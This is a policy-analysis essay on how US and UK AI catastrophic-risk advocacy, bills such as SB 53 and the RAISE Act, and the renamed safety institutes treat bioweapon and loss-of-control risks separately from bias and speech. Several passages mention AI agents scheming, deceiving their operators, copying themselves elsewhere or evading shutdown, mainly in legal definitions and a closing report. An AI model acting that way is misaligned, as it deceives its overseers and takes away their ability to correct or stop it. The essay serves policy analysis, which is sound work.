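In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far worse with an AI system that explained how to design a pathogen, obtain the materials to make it, and spread it. A pathogen reproduces, so a small release could start a pandemic, and a cure would take much longer to develop than the attack. They report that some advanced models without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. The Tokyo attack used a chemical weapon, so it is stronger evidence that such groups exist than that one of them could make a virus.

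Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) told the White House that biology and cybersecurity were the most plausible sources of an AI catastrophe over the next four years, the length of Trump's term. The group asked the administration to strengthen the US AISI to protect national security. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise called the institute's work on biological risk a vital national security interest. NTI also wanted companies that make DNA to order to improve their screening, so that customers could not simply buy the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. In its *Public Comment Response to RFI*, NTI added that promoting the same screening abroad would let American suppliers compete on equal terms.

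This is the easiest of the three arguments to separate from censorship. Hardly any politician will defend a right to a pathogen recipe, and refusing to provide one favours no party. Some of the remedies, such as DNA screening, take place in another industry and do not affect a model's answers. Where a model does refuse, Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists and other researchers prove who they are and get an answer, so access depends on the customer's identity and purpose rather than on any opinion.

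A sceptic can reply that instructions are only a small part of making a weapon, because laboratory work takes practice and a person who has read every step may still fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a test of a related question, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. For the period when advocates were making their pitch, this is good evidence against its simplest version, that a chatbot turns a beginner into a bioweapons maker.

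The trial is limited evidence of the larger risk. A study of that size can miss a modest effect, and novices may differ from people with some laboratory training, who could need help with only one or two difficult steps. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

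A developer may treat a model as over a threshold out of caution, so Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that anyone could build a weapon with it. Together, the decision and the trial support the claim that the risk is uncertain, probably higher for people with some training, and likely to change with each generation of models. That claim is narrower than the one advocates often made, but it is still a good reason to test models regularly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomed the administration's decision, in the final July 2025 plan, to have CAISI and its partners maintain such evaluations and update them as needed.

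### The moral and populist case

AE Studio had called for more "genuine conservatives" to explain AI risk to Republicans. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who calls himself a conservative and a patriot, did so in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) reproduces the speech, which had little in common with a briefing for congressional staff.

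In his speech, Miller argued that superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put the chance that it would doom humanity at well over 50%, but spent little time on extinction because, in his experience, many listeners seemed "weirdly unconcerned" and thought it speculative or distant. He spoke mostly about what would happen if the technology worked as its makers hope. He said machines would take every job and leave families dependent on welfare, and artificial companions would make human partners seem dull. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god. He wanted a worldwide halt and a campaign to stigmatize anyone who tried to build it.

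Miller said that the United States and China were racing off the same cliff. Once both understood this, he argued, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban, since cheating would be suicide. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to cheat on any treaty that cannot be verified. Which view is right depends on how sure each government is that superintelligence would be fatal, because leaders who thought they had a reasonable chance of controlling it would still be tempted to cheat.

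Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the published speech, had hoped to support an appeal to conservatives in their own language, but he thought much of the speech demonized anyone associated with building AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", members of an online movement that many safety researchers come from, among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, that moral stigma was the main source of social power available, and that technical safety work often just helped AI companies look responsible.

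The speech was also openly partisan. Miller wrote in his introduction to it that AI risk should be a human issue, not a partisan one, but he told the audience that the industry's lobbyists were helping "our political enemies" and that AI tutors would teach children leftist and secular values. Those lines may have worked well with that audience, but they would not help a Republican senator find a Democratic co-sponsor, and they revive the dispute over models' political leanings that AE Studio had tried to leave behind.

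Humans First took the populist approach further in 2026. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and at first tried to unite left and right, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). A March meeting in a New York church hall brought together an associate of Steve Bannon and a former leading member of the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, Humans First relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said the joint effort had failed because left and right use different language and work differently. Some Trump allies called the group a front for effective altruist donors, which Kremer denied.

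In May, Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, including Bannon's and Miller's. The signatories compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation and asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release, as reported in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). They cited bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, which had been the officials' strongest argument. But they asked for more than Hendrycks and colleagues had, including the power to approve releases that the House staff had warned about. Several large companies had recently agreed to give the government early access for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, but the signatories wanted reviews to be mandatory.

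Other advocates favored working with populist movements. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026) argued that political change comes from the public and that a broad movement requires some ideological discomfort. In July, the advocacy group Public First Action began a $15 million project to build conservative support for AI safeguards, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

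Humans First published a platform in October titled "America First AI Policy". It includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Export controls were already part of the pitch to officials. Visa restrictions contradict that pitch if they apply to AI researchers, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted easier immigration for AI scientists and warned that driving out the many Chinese researchers at American companies would send their talent abroad.

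### Who disclaimed bias and content moderation?

AE Studio explicitly separated existential risk from bias. Its staff complained that the left had confused the two, and described their own approach as "distinct from less serious attempts to just make AI woke".

Hendrycks and colleagues also rejected what they called "Sanctimonious AI", a model that refuses a request because the answer might harm or offend somebody. They wanted AI systems to take reasonable care not to break the law or cause injury, but said this duty did not cover "merely offending sensibilities". Their position on misinformation was closer to the middle. They worried both that false content leads to bad collective decisions and that heavy-handed censorship destroys trust, and they proposed more accurate AI forecasts as a remedy for both problems.

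They said almost nothing about discrimination by AI systems. When they did mention discrimination, they suggested loosening legal limits on background checks so that AI companies could screen employees for security risks. Those limits exist partly to prevent discrimination, so a civil-rights group would probably not consider the suggestion neutral.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and NTI relied more on omission. When the Action Plan came out, ARI's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed the group's own proposals that the plan contained, including export controls, biosecurity, help for workers and security evaluations. The list left out discrimination but included protection from synthetic media, so ARI had not avoided content altogether, though Cruz had also supported rules against fake explicit images. NTI's four priorities all concerned biological risk or the screening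 of DNA orders. A biosecurity group would probably have left out bias under any president, so the omission is poor evidence of a political strategy.

The populists did not try to separate catastrophic risk from censorship. Kremer used the censorship complaint to argue for regulation, attacking "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" for wanting to develop dangerous AI without limits. The Humans First letter also listed targeted disinformation and election integrity as concerns, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The letter's signatories included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years. If a Democratic official had sent the same list of concerns to AI companies in 2024, the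 House Judiciary staff would very likely have cited it as evidence of censorship.

Conservative institutions had their own reasons to keep speech in the AI debate. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* warned that the United States must not "become China" by letting AI enable censorship and mass surveillance, and accused Silicon Valley's models of anti-conservative bias. It cited two studies as evidence of that bias. One, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), appears to be the same work that Hendrycks and colleagues used to show that models acquire values nobody programmed. Mazeika and Hendrycks had earlier written a survey of catastrophic AI risks together. Safety researchers had offered the finding as a reason to worry about control, but the pro-Trump think tank used it as evidence of political bias.

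## How did bills on catastrophic risk leave out bias and speech?

A bill on catastrophic risk has to define the catastrophe, so bills are better evidence than speeches of what safety advocates and their allies wanted to regulate. The five most relevant American proposals from 2024 and 2025 are a framework from four US senators, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. With one partial exception, the drafters left out bias and political speech simply by listing the harms they covered. None of the five proposals has a clause that exempts either subject.

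All five apply only to very large "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Biden's 2023 order used the same figure for its reporting rules. This threshold probably excludes most of the specialised software that employers buy to sort job applications, even if that software has faults.

### The definitions

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed federal oversight of four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Their letter set no minimum number of deaths (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). Developers would have to notify the government before training a model, build in safeguards, protect the model from theft, and obtain a licence before release.

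A licence would give officials the informal leverage that House Judiciary staff later warned about, but the senators limited it. The official's evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four risks, so refusing a licence over a chatbot's politics would break the rules. That limit would help a company in court, though perhaps less in a private conversation with the official. After Trump's election, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. According to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the bill added radiological threats, gave officials 90 days to review a model, and included a presumption of approval.

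California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was broader. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text, which defines "critical harm" as any of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
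- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

The last item gave officials the most room for interpretation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then in September 2025 signed a successor, SB 53, which has no such catch-all. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to mass injury or damage in a single incident, in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

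New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used its own definition, which covered weapons and autonomous crimes but did not list evading control as a separate route to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislators agreed to change it, and the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition almost word for word.

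In September 2025, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which makes the bill a partial exception to the practice of leaving out bias and speech.

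| Proposal | Minimum deaths or damage | Main duties | Limits on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate framework (2024) | None | Safeguards against four weapons risks | Licence required |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" or, for some harms, $500 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | No release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
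| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours | No release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Published safety framework and test summaries, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act (2026 text) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | None |
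| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | None | Federal testing; code, training data and model weights on request | No release by a developer that refuses to take part |

Some of the bills also set thresholds based on training cost or revenue. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, while SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

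Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as requiring "testing and approval" before release. But the bill would let a developer release a model that had done badly on the tests, as long as the developer had handed over its materials and taken them. A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, and within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that included licensing requirements. Critics of licensing therefore had a reason to object even though the bill did not create a licence.

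The express exclusions mostly concern what caused the harm. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, harm from other software when the model did not materially contribute to that harm, and lawful activity by the federal government. Of all the provisions in these texts, the exclusion for public information comes closest to protecting speech, because a developer need not treat a chatbot's summary of a library book as a catastrophic risk.

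### What the sponsors said about bias

The four senators gave the clearest explanation for leaving out bias and speech. They named disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, election integrity and the future of work as other concerns about AI, and told Senate leaders that solutions to these problems "will be important". They wrote that their own framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney and Moran spoke of national security and American competitiveness, while Reed also mentioned AI's "ethical issues". The framework left other problems to other bills, so a Democrat could sign it without giving up on civil rights.

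California's legislators gave no reason for leaving bias out of SB 53. In their findings, they mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and explain that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies. The California State Assembly's committee analysis calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch, with a focus on transparency. Breadth was also a concern with the first RAISE Act. Hochul wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

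The narrowing in 2025 mainly concerned the burden on companies, because SB 1047's definition of harm had already left out bias in 2024, before Trump's second term. The groups behind SB 53, which the California Legislature lists as Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, inherited a definition that already suited an appeal to Republicans. Both California bills also provide for a public computing cluster, which SB 1047's drafters wanted to support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. The word "equitable" survives from the older vocabulary, but the clause places no requirements on developers' models.

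### Four cases

Suppose four AI systems all exceed the size threshold. The first helps a user make a pathogen. The second ranks job applicants and marks women down. The third is a chatbot that refuses to answer a question about politics, and the fourth is an agent that evades its operator's attempt to shut it down.

| | Pathogen | Hiring bias | Political refusal | Evading shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
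| Senate framework | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | No | No | Yes, in part |
| RAISE Act (June 2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes, in part |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes, if catastrophe is a real risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | No | Yes | No | No |

The pathogen is the easiest case, but under SB 53 the help must be "expert-level" and the information must not already be public in similar form. A model that repeats textbook material would not qualify, but one that works out why a particular laboratory step keeps failing probably would. The definition covers foreseeable risk, so nobody has to have died. A specialised biology model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside all five proposals. The Senate framework names models intended for bioengineering but applies the size threshold to them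 too.

Laws on catastrophic risk can affect what a chatbot says, since one obvious safeguard is to refuse a request for a pathogen recipe. Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own safeguards and publishes a description of them.

A hiring model biased against women falls outside the state bills even if it costs them a billion dollars in wages. Discrimination does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, and it is ordinarily a civil wrong, not one of the crimes the drafters had in mind. The employer may still be breaking civil-rights law, which these bills leave in force. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, widespread discrimination might count as an erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. But that clause joins its items with "and", so a court could decide that an incident must also harm competition.

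No state bill requires a developer's chatbot to answer political questions or to refuse them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill probably doesn't either, but its definition of loss of control is very wide. It includes any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming". If a developer told its chatbot to discuss politics and the chatbot refused, that would literally be a loss-of-control scenario. The definition ends with a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity", which suggests that the senators had more serious failures in mind. If the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse, only the phrase about a significant erosion of civil liberties could apply, and a single refusal would hardly qualify.

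The phrase "civil liberties" might appeal to both parties, since conservatives may take it to include freedom from censorship and liberals may think first of discrimination or surveillance. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described Hawley's bill as testing for weaponization and loss of control. That description did not mention civil liberties.

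The bills differ most in how they treat an AI agent that evades shutdown. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly covers subverting "shutdown mechanisms" and requires no injury. The Senate framework covers such an agent only if it is also making a weapon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control, objected to this gap in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), pointing out that a system could cause catastrophe even when well-meaning people were using it.

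SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's computer. Developers would have had to report such an escape if it made a critical harm more likely. The first RAISE Act had a similar reporting rule but no shutdown requirement. Under SB 53, a developer must report an agent that deceives it to get around its controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

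### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) regulated discrimination, which these drafters had avoided. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment "or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, colour, disability or ethnicity. Because the definition included impact, a system could violate the law without anybody intending to discriminate. The act applied to "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. It had no casualty threshold, and a small model could do as much harm under its definition as a large one.

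Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 with stated reservations, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It never took effect in its original form. Legislators moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 9 April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act. The company claimed, among other things, that it compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

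The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while legislators worked on a replacement.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez and Monica Duran sponsored both the original and the replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. From January 2027, the new law will require transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*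 (2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes a "near total collapse" of such broad protections that year. New York was a partial exception, where the Senate passed a Colorado-style bill in June.

Opponents had practical reasons to group Colorado's act with the catastrophic-risk bills. Many businesses had trouble with the number of different state rules, whatever their subject. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, treats frontier-model, chatbot and discrimination laws as parts of one "patchwork", and argues that rules for the largest developers also affect startups that build on their models. Colorado's act and SB 1047 were also legally similar, since both used a duty of care and required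 companies to assess risks in advance.

Bills that left out bias could still face objections over speech. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws targeted those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The first complaint fits Colorado's act. The second could apply to SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements, although a safety report describes a company's product rather than expressing a political opinion. Some of Trump's allies also accused Anthropic of using state laws to spread "woke AI".

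### Who sponsored the state bills?

Republican legislators distinguished bills on catastrophic risk from bills on bias and speech. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on frontier-model transparency, apparently including California's and New York's. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. If the count includes those two states, Republicans proposed most of the newer bills. Even New York's RAISE Act had a Republican co-sponsor, George Borrello, according to BillTrack50.

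IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists catastrophic-risk bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah for the 2026 session. The bills in Republican states did not become law. Brennen found that by July, Illinois was the only state about to join California and New York in having a full frontier law. All three states have Democratic legislatures. The Illinois bill, SB 315, adds outside audits from 2028, and OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills elsewhere. Connecticut adopted only the protections for whistleblowers.

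Utah came closest to testing whether a narrow bill could survive Republican politics. Its HB 286 had Republican sponsors in both chambers and passed a House committee unanimously, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The White House then reportedly told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that the bill went against the administration's AI agenda. If the bill followed the California model, it contained no racial equity or misinformation rules like those of Colorado or the Biden administration for the White House to object to. But the sponsors had added a requirement, absent from California's SB 53, that large developers publish child-protection plans for their chatbots. Such a plan would almost certainly include rules about what a chatbot may say to a child.

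## Why were the British and American AI safety institutes renamed, and what changed?

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in late 2023 and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Both governments kept their institutes and the tests for dangerous capabilities. British ministers announced that theirs would not work on bias or free speech. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship, then named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks the institute would keep testing for. Both governments therefore separated dangerous capabilities from speech issues roughly as safety advocates did, but it is much less clear that the advocates influenced them.

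### Britain

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. By early 2025 its remit covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures work.

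On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on subjects including how to prevent abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

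Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start". Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament two slightly different explanations. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech, which sounds like a change. In a written statement the same day, he wrote that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A department spokesperson went further, saying that bias and free speech had "never been priorities", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*.

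These accounts are consistent with Sunak's only if the institute was allowed to study bias but rarely made it a priority, which is plausible given Hogarth's description. If so, Kyle mostly withdrew a promise rather than ending existing work. That was still a loss to campaigners, who can hold a government to a promise.

Kyle had also changed the vocabulary, using the critics' term, "freedom of speech", to disclaim work that Sunak had described in terms of misinformation. Both phrases refer to much the same work, but people who want a government to do it usually call it tackling misinformation, while people who want the government to stop talk about free speech.

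The British institute still covers some harmful content, including images of child sexual abuse and messages that fraudsters write with chatbots. Kyle also promised to protect people from anyone who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could cover a hostile state's propaganda. The new remit seems to depend on whether somebody is committing a crime or attacking the country. It excludes lawful but offensive chatbot answers and hiring models that mark women down.

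### The objections in Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to dropping bias from the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at Ada Lovelace, said that the government had committed to dealing with harms from bias through AISI and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, argued that if the government stopped asking what data AI companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter themselves.

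The government replied that other teams handled bias. Kyle named two programmes in his department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, or ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. This answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but it is less convincing as an answer to Birtwistle. AISI tests new models in cooperation with the companies that build them. A programme that funds remedies for discrimination probably can't, so moving bias elsewhere may have meant studying it with weaker tools.

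AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, raised a different concern. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, did not mention bias but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would let advanced AI systems be approved for defence before they were ready. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate this use, since an adversary could extract sensitive training data or exploit a model's weaknesses, but wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

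The government gave grounds for that concern in the same press release, where it announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI evaluates, and quoted the company's chief executive. A different government unit was responsible for the partnership, which mainly concerned public services and scientific research, so it doesn't show that the company influenced any test. But the same government was seeking the company's help with economic growth while judging how dangerous its products were.

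### The United States before the renaming

In February 2025, the Trump administration planned to include the US AI Safety Institute in mass dismissals of probationary employees, the recent hires whom the government can most easily fire, Axios reported. Most of the institute's employees were probationary because it was so new. Axios could not establish whether officials objected to the institute's work or simply found its staff easy to dismiss. The administration was making similar cuts across the government, and those planned at NIST, the institute's parent agency, also threatened a programme to make more computer chips in America, a goal Trump's allies shared.

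The administration had also left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the Paris summit, where Vance played down safety. But Lutnick, who as commerce secretary would decide the institute's future, had praised NIST at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier, saying it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that they understood AI, according to Fortune (2025).

The next change came in March, when NIST sent an updated research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of outside advisers, as summarised in Fast Feed's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The agreement no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. Members were asked to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The agreement also added an emphasis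 on "putting America first" and dropped work on tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label synthetic media.

Two of these deletions match complaints Republicans had already made. Ted Cruz had attacked the consortium for asking members to promote "fairness", and labelling synthetic media was the part of the institute's work closest to speech. But NIST deleted "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", so the agreement did not separate catastrophic risk from bias as the advocates wanted. NIST also kept bias in the consortium's work, but changed the concern from unfair treatment of groups to political slant in a model's answers.

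### Lutnick's statement and the new tasks

U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long gone on "under the guise of national security". He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, but in the next sentence said that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

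Lutnick's accusation is odd because other Republicans had accused officials of hiding censorship behind safety or equity, while they generally accepted national security as a justification. He also gave no example of the institute censoring anyone, and it had little power to do so because its agreements with developers were voluntary.

The list of tasks is more informative than the quotation. The middle column of the table below combines the three founding missions listed in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) with the institute's early work on guidelines and synthetic media.

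| | US AISI, early aims | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Standard measures for frontier models; guidance on evaluation and reducing risk | Guidance on measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Testing | Evaluating models; advancing the science of testing for safety | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
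| Rival countries' AI | Not listed | Comparing American and adversaries' systems; tracking the use of foreign systems |
| Hidden threats | Not listed | Looking for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Other agencies | Not listed | Developing and running tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other governments | Coordinating with partners on reducing risk | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensuring American dominance of international standards |
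| Synthetic media | Ways to authenticate content and detect fakes | Not listed |

The list of the US AISI's early aims is short, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the institute never did such work. The entries on guidelines and testing are better evidence, and they show that CAISI kept most of its predecessor's work in those areas. The clearest reversal is in dealings with other governments. The US AISI set out to work with foreign partners on reducing risk, while CAISI's job is partly to protect American companies from foreign rules. That change is unrelated to bias, which appears in neither column.

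Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had asked the White House to strengthen the institute, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie, writing for the group, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvão and colleagues saw a move towards "accelerationism", by which they meant putting speed and competition above other aims. They thought a focus on security was measurable but potentially narrow, and doubted that CAISI would preserve work on long-term risks.

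They also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. About 94% of the civil-society submissions focused on the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured acceleration. Because the commenters were self-selected, these figures are a poor guide to public opinion, but they show that Lutnick's emphasis was closer to the companies' requests than to civil society's.

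MacKenzie's reading fits the new list's entries on testing, and Carvão and colleagues' reading fits those on foreign governments. Both had reasons for their emphasis, since an advocacy group that had lobbied to save the institute could present its survival as a success, while critics who wanted broader oversight could point to what the list left out.

In September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Here the term just means AI, not superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Officials replaced "AI" with "SI" on the center's website but left its six tasks almost exactly as they were (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super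 Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

NIST also dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, making it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST said it was reorienting the group to carry out Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan. Yet the new consortium's topics include chemical and biological security and "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", according to ANSI (2026), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States. "Bias" there may mean any systematic error in a model, including political bias, so the entry doesn't show that work on discrimination continued.

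### Harm without a perpetrator

On the day of Kyle's announcement, the Center for AI Policy, the catastrophic-risk lobbying group that had praised the 2024 Senate bills, warned of a gap in the new British remit. According to its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the harms on the government's list all had "a clear perpetrator": a terrorist, hacker, fraudster or abuser. An AI system that runs a power grid or water supply could malfunction without an attacker. AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down. The group compared focusing only on misuse to checking who is flying a plane but not whether the plane is safe.

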